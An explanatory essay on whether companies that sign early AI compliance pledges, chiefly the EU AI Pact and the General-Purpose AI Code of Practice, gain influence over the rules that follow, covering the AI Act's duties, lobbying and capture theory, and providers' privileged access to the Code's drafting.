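# Do early AI compliance pledges let the firms that sign them shape the rules that follow?

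## The pledges, the code and the law

An early compliance pledge is a company's public promise to meet a law's requirements before they become binding. Those requirements often apply only years after the law passes, and officials use that time to write the codes, guidance and technical standards that turn general duties into specific ones. A company that has pledged early is often in touch with those officials while they write, which may give it influence over the rules. Companies that already have influence may also be more likely to pledge.

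The European Union is the main case, because it has a binding law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, and two voluntary schemes attached to it. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the first scheme, the AI Pact, organisations promise to prepare for the Act before its deadlines. The second, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), followed on 10 July 2025 and gives companies that build widely usable AI models a way to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the Pact's pledges, organised the writing of the Code and enforces the Act's rules on the models that the Code covers.

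### What the Act asks of model providers

Most of the Act deals with AI systems (roughly, finished products), and its requirements are stricter for riskier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a class of "high-risk" uses that includes software for sorting CVs, marking exams or scoring credit. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and which other companies use to build their own systems. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

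The amount of computation used to train a model roughly determines which duties its provider has. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* classes a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The Commission is reviewing the second threshold.

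The European Commission's *Article 53*, as amended to July 2026, sets out four main duties for GPAI providers. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify when rightsholders have opted their work out of data mining. They must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

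artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means, in short, a danger specific to the most capable models that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

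These duties are very general. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much, so someone has to decide, and providers have an interest in who does.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* contains the procedure that legislators chose. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice covering the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It may invite all GPAI providers and the national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up", while civil society, academics and companies further down the supply chain "may support the process". The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must also aim for a code that takes due account of everyone with an interest, affected people included. Still, the wording gives providers a more central place than their critics, and it does so whether or not they have pledged anything. Companies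 also had a reason to take part. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

### The AI Pact

Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, announced the idea of the Pact on 24 May 2023, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. He had just met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels. Breton said the two had agreed that they could not wait for the law to apply and would work with AI developers on a voluntary pact in the meantime (Liboreiro, 2023, *'We can't afford to wait'*). Google did not immediately comment, and nobody had yet settled what the pact would contain, so the episode shows little more than that a large company was present at the launch of the scheme.

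The European Commission's first call for interest, in November 2023, drew responses from some 700 companies (Euronews, 2024). In July 2024 it circulated draft pledges for comment (Privacy World, *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact*, 2024). The Commission says the final text reflects stakeholders' feedback. Organisations in the Pact's network therefore helped word the pledges that some of them later made, as would be expected in a voluntary scheme that needed signatures.

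On 25 September 2024 the Commission presented the first signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* put the number at 115, about one for every six companies that had shown interest.

Each signatory agreed to make "best efforts" on three core commitments, which the EU AI Office (2024) set out in a document of three pages:

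- adopt a strategy for governing AI in the organisation and for working towards compliance with the Act;
- map, as far as feasible, the AI systems it provides or uses in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk;
- promote AI literacy among staff, meaning enough understanding to use the systems sensibly.

Signatories could also make optional commitments, ten for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for those that use them. A developer could promise to log what its systems do, check the quality of its training data or make AI-generated images detectable. An employer could promise to tell workers when it brings AI into the workplace. More than half of the first signatories made some of these optional commitments, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). The pledges are not legally binding, but signatories agreed to their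 publication and to a progress report after twelve months.

The Pact's pledges exclude general-purpose AI (GPAI) models by design. In a footnote, the AI Office explained that the codes of practice would mostly deal with GPAI requirements and that organisations should leave those requirements out of their Pact commitments. The text that OpenAI and Google signed in September 2024 therefore contained no promise to document a GPAI model, summarise its training data, test it for systemic risk or report an incident with it. The closest pledge, an optional one on making AI-generated content detectable, relates to a different part of the Act. A company that signed only the Pact has not complied early with anything in Articles 53 or 55. If signing helped the company shape the Code, the help must have come through contacts and goodwill, because the pledges did not cover the Code's subject.

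By December 2025 more than 230 organisations had signed pledges, and the European Commission's public list of them includes Microsoft, Porsche, Booking.com and Brittany Ferries. The Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of signatories were based in the EU and 23 per cent in the United States, and that software firms were the largest group, at 37 per cent. The same article counts 3,265 organisations in the Pact, but most of these had only joined its network, which is open to anyone and offers webinars and an exchange of experience. Of those that had signed pledges, 105 had sent in progress reports by then.

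### The Code of Practice

The Code is a much more demanding document, and far fewer companies have signed it. Independent experts wrote it over four drafts, with comments from providers and many others. The final version has 40 measures, according to Marcelin and Apraxine's (2025) briefing for members of the European Parliament, *The European Union's AI code of practice*. The measures are grouped into three chapters, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* matches each chapter to an article of the Act. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all GPAI providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers with systemic-risk models.

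The first two chapters are short. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes three measures in the Transparency chapter, built around a standard form on which the provider records details such as the model's architecture, data sources and training energy use. The provider keeps this record for at least ten years and normally answers a downstream company's request within 14 days. The Copyright chapter has five measures. Signatories may collect only lawfully accessible material from the web and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers should not access. They must also give rightsholders a way to complain.

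The remaining 32 measures are in the Safety and Security chapter. Under these, a provider writes a safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework has to state when the provider will test a model, which tiers of risk it recognises and what it will do when a model reaches each tier. Before releasing a model, the provider sends the AI Office a report on the risks it found, how it tested for them and what outside evaluators concluded. If an incident disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider has two days to report it. The chapter is specific about procedure but much less so about how much risk is tolerable. Each signatory sets its own acceptance criteria and has to justify them.

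The Commission lists twenty-one companies as full signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. Because the European Commission and the AI Board have assessed the Code as adequate, a provider may point to it as its way of demonstrating compliance with the Act. But the Code creates no presumption of conformity, so a regulator or court does not have to start by assuming that a provider following it obeys the Act. The practical benefit is larger, because the Commission's questions and answers on signing promise that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission also undertook to presume good faith if companies had not put every measure in place immediately after signing.

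Firms that do not sign the Code have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's. A company that has rejected the Code may therefore still have to measure itself against it. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and will ask signatories to consider any new text.

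### How strongly each kind of rule binds

Influence over a rule matters more when the rule is more binding. The Act and any law that amends it rank highest. They bind every company within their scope, and only the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments can adopt them. The Commission can add binding detail where the Act empowers it to, for example by changing the annexes that list what a provider's documentation must contain. The template for summarising training data looks like guidance but also ranks close to this level, because Article 53 obliges providers to use it.

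Harmonised standards come next. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and following them is voluntary. Once a reference to a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to conform with the Act's duties to the extent that the standard covers them. The Code carries no such presumption. The Act treats the Code as a stopgap that providers may rely on "until a harmonised standard is published".

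The Code therefore carries less legal weight than a standard. The Commission's guidelines carry even less, because they explain how the Commission reads the Act and contain no commitments to sign, though a provider would be unwise to ignore the enforcer's reading. Guidelines on which companies the GPAI duties cover appeared on 18 July 2025 and the training-data template on 24 July, according to the Portuguese government's *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. The Pact's pledges rank lowest because they have no legal effect.

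For almost two years the Commission had a way to strengthen the Code's legal status. The original Article 56(6) allowed it to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member-state experts can block, and so give the code "a general validity within the Union". Marcelin and Apraxine still described that option as open in August 2025. The Act did not define what general validity would mean for a provider that had refused to sign. On the broadest reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way for any provider to show compliance.

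The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, removed this power. The legislators reasoned that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties and publishes its view. The AI Board, which used to share in that assessment, now gives an opinion of which the Commission must take "utmost account". Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure has gone, but the legislators say they intend providers to be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate.

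The amended text in *Article 56* still allows the Commission to impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. But the Commission can no longer give a code general validity, which would have extended it to companies that have not signed. Providers therefore cannot have any terms they won in the drafting imposed on competitors by that route.

### The order of events

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers, which include demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, began six days later. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

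| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | Breton announces the plan for an AI Pact after meeting Pichai |
| November 2023 | The Commission opens the first call for interest in the Pact |
| July 2024 | The Commission circulates draft pledges; on 30 July the AI Office invites participants for the drafting of the Code |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 25 September 2024 | The first 115 organisations sign the Pact's pledges |
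| 30 September 2024 | The drafting of the Code opens with a plenary meeting |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the Code passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board publish their finding that the Code is adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for GPAI providers begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
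| 30 January 2026 | The Signatory Taskforce, a forum of Code signatories chaired by the AI Office, meets for the first time |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties begins |

Providers could sign the Code only once it was finished, so signing cannot have given anyone a say in the first version. A signature could matter only for what came after 10 July 2025, such as the AI Office's reading of the Code, later updates to it, or the AI Omnibus. Pact signatures came five days before the drafting began, but the AI Office had called for participants in July 2024, when the Pact had no signatories. The prospect of a Code signature could still have mattered during drafting, because a provider could say it would sign one version and refuse another, and the Commission wanted the large providers to sign.

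## How a pledge could lead to influence, and how to test for it

A pledge cannot change a rule by itself. Someone who writes or applies the rule has to act differently because a company signed. That could happen in four ways:

- access: officials meet signatories earlier or more often than they meet other companies;
- template: signatories put their practices in writing, and drafters who need a text copy it;
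- pre-emption: voluntary action weakens the case for a strict rule;
- interpretation: signing admits a company to a body that later discusses what the rule means in practice.

In the EU, these routes opened at different times. The AI Act was already in force when the first companies signed the Pact, so their pledges could not have prevented the law. They could still have weakened the case for a demanding code or strengthened the case for amending the Act. The interpretation route opened only in January 2026, when the Signatory Taskforce first met.

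### Help for officials who already agree

Most theories treat lobbying either as an exchange, in which an interest group gives something such as campaign money for a vote, or as persuasion, in which it changes a politician's mind with information. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed out that lobbyists in Washington mostly spend their time with politicians who already support them, which fits neither theory. The sums are also oddly small. In one analysis of US farm bills that they cite, farm groups apparently won votes by adding only $180 to their contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Groups with no campaign money to offer also get meetings. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, note that a large body of evidence fits badly with the idea of lobbying as an exchange.

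Hall and Deardorff themselves argue that lobbyists subsidise their allies. A legislator cares about many issues and has too little time and staff for all of them. A lobbyist specialises in a few and can supply analysis, draft text and news of what other politicians intend. If the lobbyist provides notes for a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway, the legislator can use the time saved for something else. More often, they argue, the help works like a matching grant, because the legislator has to put in effort to use it. For instance, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, and the legislator tells an aide to drop other work and develop it. The lobbyist's issue then gets more attention, and some other issue may get less, without any change in the legislator's opinions.

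The model describes elected members of the US Congress. Officials at the AI Office are not elected, but they too have had to turn general duties into detailed rules about an unfamiliar technology, and to do so by a deadline. A pledge could make a company more useful to them. In Hall and Deardorff's account, politicians recognise allies partly by their public positions, so a pledge marks the company as an ally. It can also commit the company to produce material that officials can use, such as a progress report. But the same theory explains why campaign groups with good research get access, and a university or charity could help the AI Office in the same way if it knew enough about AI models.

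This kind of influence leaves few traces. An official might want both clear deadlines for reporting incidents and independent testing of models, but have time to draft only one. If a company supplies workable text on deadlines, the official drafts the deadlines. The company has then changed the rule without changing the official's mind, so the official can truthfully deny having given way to anyone.

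A company has an obvious reason to want drafters to use text it wrote, since it already does what the text describes. But drafters can also treat a voluntary text as a starting point and ask for more. In spring 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included promises to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to work towards sharing information. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) treated these promises as groundwork in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the period when experts were drafting the Code. They proposed that the Code commit providers to much more, including giving evaluators access to versions of a model without its safety mitigations. To tell whether a company benefited when drafters copied from its pledge, we therefore need to know which parts they kept and what they added.

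### Voluntary action that heads off a law

The theory of pre-emption comes largely from work on pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled regulation as something consumers can obtain only by organising politically, which is costly. In this model, firms can deter consumers from organising by restraining themselves first.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 30, so a successful campaign would leave them 20 better off. If firms volunteer improvements worth 25, the law would add only another 25, which is less than the campaign would cost, so consumers don't campaign. They gain 25 instead of 20, and the firms avoid the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy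 are counted. Pre-emption can therefore be good for the public, but in this example only if the firms deliver. Consumers who give up their campaign expecting 25 and then receive 5 are worse off than if they had campaigned.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat by membership of conservation groups. The finding supports the first half of the theory, that firms respond to the prospect of a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) added activists to the model. Being able to regulate itself hurts a firm when there is no regulator, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to force it to act. The firm benefits from that ability if a regulator exists, and it restrains itself to pre-empt public rules. A pledge is therefore more attractive to a firm that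 faces a regulator.

The second half of the theory is that voluntary action makes people less keen on public rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

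Officials took part as well as voters, so the result is more relevant to a technical code than an opinion poll would be. But the experiments measured demand for regulation, not the laws that followed, and they concerned pollution. The finding about full participation also makes the AI Pact less likely to have worked as a way to pre-empt regulation, since most of the companies that had shown interest did not sign at the launch. Companies also could not easily cite pledges that left out GPAI models as a reason for softer rules on those models.

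### A place where companies discuss the rules

Rules still need interpreting after they are finished. For example, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them by state-of-the-art methods, which change quickly. A forum that meets regularly can discuss such points with little publicity. The Signatory Taskforce is a forum for firms that sign the Code, so the link between signing and getting a seat needs no proof. It is uncertain whether a seat gives a firm a say in the outcome.

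Paskov and colleagues had proposed a different kind of taskforce, a group of vetted independent researchers who would keep the standards for testing GPAI models up to date. They considered placing it within one of two bodies under the Act, either a scientific panel whose members must be independent of industry or an advisory forum that could include industry experts. They wrote that in either case its success would depend on direct exchange with providers' experts, and they named capture among the risks. A taskforce without company members would still depend on companies, but they would not make its decisions.

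In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more worried about the companies' role. They argue that the discretion the Act leaves to providers, together with industry involvement in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. To show that this had happened, researchers would have to compare a standards body's decisions with its industry members' requests.

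### What a pledge is worth to the company that signs

Suppose that a strict rule would cost a company 100, a weak rule 40 and a pledge 10, and that the company pays for the pledge on top of whichever rule follows. A weak rule would save it 60 compared with a strict one. Signing to influence the rule is therefore worth the cost if it lowers the chance of the strict rule by more than 10/60, or about 17 percentage points. The table below assumes that the two rules are equally likely without a pledge.

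| | Chance of strict rule | Expected cost of the rule | Cost of pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 50% | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Pledge with a small effect | 40% | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Pledge that breaks even | 33⅓% | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Pledge with a larger effect | 30% | 58 | 10 | 68 |

The threshold falls if the work also counts towards later compliance. If a company would have to spend 8 of the 10 anyway, it pays only 2 extra for the pledge, and a reduction of one thirtieth in the chance of the strict rule is enough. This case is realistic for the Pact, because the Act will apply to many of its signatories whether or not they sign.

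A weaker rule also benefits companies that have not signed, which gives each company a reason to leave the signing to others. Suppose five companies with these costs could together cut the chance of the strict rule by 30 percentage points, with each signature contributing 6. If all five sign, each saves 18 and pays 10, for a gain of 8. A company that stays out while the other four sign saves 14.4 and pays nothing. Since each company gains more by staying out, all five might refuse to sign.

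That temptation disappears if only a complete set of signatures impresses officials, because any one refusal spoils the effect for everybody. Malhotra and colleagues' result on full participation suggests that completeness matters at least somewhat. A need for completeness would also strengthen a large company's threat to withhold its signature.

For a company that already does everything in the pledge, signing costs perhaps 1, for the paperwork. If the publicity is worth 2, the company signs even if it expects no influence. Such companies may also tend to be large, with legal and policy staff who already know the officials. A comparison of signers with non-signers would then show that signers got more of what they wanted, even if the signatures had changed nothing. This is a selection effect, because the two groups differed before anyone signed. So neither signing nor getting what it wanted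 afterwards proves that a company gained influence from the pledge.

Such a company may even prefer the strict rule. If that rule would cost it 5 and its rivals 100, it has a reason to ask for it. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of domestic health and safety standards, sets out conditions under which firms seek stricter standards on their own products, and shows how they can get them by choosing what information to give regulators. Innes and Sam (2008) list raising rivals' costs among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, along with attracting fewer inspections. A company that signs to get fewer inspections gains something from the regulator without changing the rule. The Commission's promises about enforcement give providers a similar motive to sign the Code.

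### When influence becomes capture

Even if a company did change a rule by signing, the change could be good or bad for the public. The pessimistic view goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly works for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, though his idea has become closely associated with the phrase. Later economists tried to explain how capture works. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models of several channels, including information from lobbyists, coercive pressure and the "revolving door" between public office and industry jobs.

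*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition is so broad that it includes a company correcting a technical error in a draft.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more narrowly, as an industry "consistently or repeatedly" turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. This definition is more useful for judging pledges because it separates capture from expertise transfer, in which companies give regulators knowledge that makes a rule work better for its own purpose. It is also harder to satisfy. Wallach's review of the book reports Carpenter and Moss's complaint that most people who allege capture make no effort to establish a well-specified causal claim. *Detecting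 and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) adds that several generations of research have offered evidence of partial association or correlation. Moss and Carpenter also conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so companies could capture one part of a code and lose the argument over another.

There are good reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that the technology changes fast, that companies know much more about it than regulators do, and that a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who often work for the companies that the rules will bind.

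The evidence is less clear than this argument suggests. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. This is not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

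However, citations measure only part of what a company knows. A provider has no source to cite for its unpublished experience of testing its own models, but it can describe that experience in a meeting. The result is stronger evidence about public consultations than about private contact. Even on consultations, the US research that Tran and colleagues review has mixed findings. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later ones found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, did.

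### Four tests

One test is whether signers got more than non-signers of similar size that sell similar products and lobbied about as much beforehand. Figures from before the signing make this comparison much stronger. Suppose signers win six requests in ten after signing and non-signers win three. If they won five and two beforehand, both groups improved by one and signing explains none of the gap. Very few companies build the most capable models, so comparable non-signers are scarce. The comparison also misses anything that helps signers and non-signers alike, such as a softer rule for everyone. It works best for meetings, invitations and seats, which some companies get and others do not.

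To test for influence on a rule's wording, it is better to check whether the text moved towards what signatories had asked for. That takes dated requests, successive drafts and a full count of the requests that failed. A move towards a weaker rule does not show influence by itself, because some companies want strict rules. Nor does the fact that officials cited a company's comments. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 US federal rules by the researcher Love, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that they can defend in court. Requests can also mislead, because a company may ask for more than it expects to get. A drafter who meets it halfway may then have given it everything it wanted.

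If the text did change, the next question is whether the change served the rule's purpose. The Act's own aims, which include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, are a reasonable standard. Suppose a company persuades drafters to delete a compulsory test. Paskov and colleagues point to benchmarks whose results shift with the phrasing of the questions, and deleting an unreliable test like that could improve the rule while saving the company money. If the test works and is merely expensive, deleting it benefits the company and harms the public. The company has the same incentive to call the test useless in both cases, so drafters need advice from people outside the company who can judge whether the test works.

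Finally, something other than the pledge may explain the change. Member states or a looming deadline can push a text toward what signatories want, and companies continue their ordinary lobbying whether they sign or not. Some of that lobbying goes through trade associations. In Tran and colleagues' data, these associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the detailed argument to them. If officials had settled on a change before anyone promised to sign, the pledge did not cause it. Documents are better evidence than timing, especially those in which officials say they invited a company, used its text or dropped a demand because it had signed or they hoped it would.

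## Who got access to the drafting of the code

Of the four routes, access is the easiest to check. Legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late in their negotiations and, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, left the provisions on it relatively underspecified. Thirteen independent experts had to supply the detail when they wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, which made access to them valuable.

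### How the drafting worked

The AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the Code in private. It chose a more open process after considerable public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 30 July 2024, the Office invited model providers, other businesses, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to apply by 25 August.

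The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different entry conditions for different groups. Providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Campaign groups and rightsholders' organisations needed an actual presence there and had to document that they represented the people the Code would affect. The AI Office encouraged organisations that spoke only for themselves to work through a larger body. Academics and other experts could apply from anywhere but took part as individuals. Participation was unpaid, which is a smaller problem for a company with a policy department than for a charity that can spare one person.

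The thirteen experts were the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the others on assessing systemic risks, reducing them, and providers' internal governance. The chairs who signed the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, and candidates had to declare their interests. The chairs' main task was to synthesise everyone else's submissions. The call did not provide for votes, so a comment's influence depended largely on how the chairs used it.

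Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Only eligible applicants who had met the August deadline could join, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs then worked in rounds, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives most of the dates.

| Draft | Main contributions beforehand |
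|---|---|
| First, 14 November 2024 | Almost 430 responses to a public consultation; provider workshop on 23 October |
| Second, 19 December 2024 | Working groups in the week of 18 November; 354 written comments; provider workshops |
| Third, 11 March 2025 | Working groups in the week of 13 January; provider workshops in the week of 20 January; written comments |
| Final, 10 July 2025 | Working groups in the week of 17 March; provider workshops in the week of 24 March; written comments until 30 March |

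The working groups had three rounds of meetings on the drafts, while providers had four rounds of workshops. Providers' extra workshop took place in October, before there was a draft.

### What providers had that others did not

Providers could attend the plenary and the working groups like everyone else, and they also had the workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes a discussion of all four working groups' subjects, led by the chairs, who would ask questions based, for instance, on providers' consultation responses. Chatham House rules applied, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised to give high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary.

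According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the consultation and this workshop formed the basis of the first draft. Other participants had answered the consultation in writing, but their working groups first discussed a text with the chairs four days after the draft came out. Talking to the chairs early is useful because suggesting wording before a draft exists is usually easier than objecting to wording afterwards. But the advantage was not permanent, as the chairs had streamlined the structure and refined the commitments by the third draft (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

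*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, gives the most detailed account of the access everyone else had. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and the report is openly partisan. It relies on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft sent to member states. Most of the people it quotes by name on the procedure work for civil society groups or rightsholders, so it is better evidence of how the process looked to them than of what happened inside the workshops.

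According to this report, participants in the large online meetings had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute their microphones or write in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, said they could react to speakers only with emojis.

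By contrast, the European Commission says that participants in the November meetings could give verbal feedback, put questions to the chairs and answer interactive polls. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Corporate Europe Observatory also mentions speaking slots that participants could apply for. Evidently, a few people could speak while most could not. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the deadline for requesting a slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the document under discussion.

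Some of the other complaints were about information. Nicole Pfister Fetz, who heads the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Sources also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had not received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. In December 2024 the Commission was still saying it would share them. The Commission published working-group minutes and a participant list online for its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, so it could have been more open about this one while keeping the same basic procedure.

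The order of the meetings made the missing minutes matter more. In January and March, the provider workshops took place a week after the working groups, which providers also attended. Providers could therefore use the workshops to answer what campaigners and rightsholders had said in the working groups. Without minutes of the workshops, campaigners and rightsholders could not respond in turn.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. One source at a non-profit said that large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations put together. That is an impression rather than a count, but short deadlines are harder on an organisation that relies on one or two people to follow the whole process.

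Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the numbers alone. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to the provider workshops, which implies a little over thirty in all. About 350 other organisations took part, so providers were roughly one organisation in twelve.

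The chairs wrote the text, and providers could talk to them without competing for votes. Being outnumbered could have hurt providers on Slido, where thirty companies would struggle to get a question into the top ten if the other 350 organisations wanted different ones. But the Slido votes decided only which questions came up in a meeting.

According to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the campaigners' criticism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had been able to engage through the same channels. The claim about the same channels is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, in which it promised providers dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". A better defence, which the call supports, is that the Code would apply to providers,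 Article 56 gives them a central role in the drafting, and the AI Office announced their extra meetings before anyone applied. Oliver and colleagues wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible while leaving enough time to discuss key questions.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given providers direct access. Some participants without access to the workshops were satisfied. The non-profit Partnership on AI says in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it contributed to all four working groups, commented on several drafts and found most of its recommendations in the final Code. This suggests that written comments could influence the Code, but the chairs might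 have adopted the same ideas anyway. Partnership on AI is also not a typical outsider, since several large technology companies helped to found it.

### The consultants

The AI Office also paid a consortium to support the drafting. Its members were two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. In its call, the AI Office had described such work as logistical and administrative, with tasks such as "consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising can affect which points reach the chairs, because the first draft alone drew 354 comments and a busy chair may read some of them only in summary.

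All three organisations had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt Copilot, its AI assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can give input on CEPS's research priorities.

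Under EU financial rules, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to work independently and impartially. Whether these ties went that far is debatable. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. He thought these ties could compromise the contractors and might be politically problematic, though not illegal. Nobody in the report describes a comment the consultants left out or a summary they slanted. The evidence therefore concerns a risk of bias, and showing actual bias would require comparing the summaries with the original comments.

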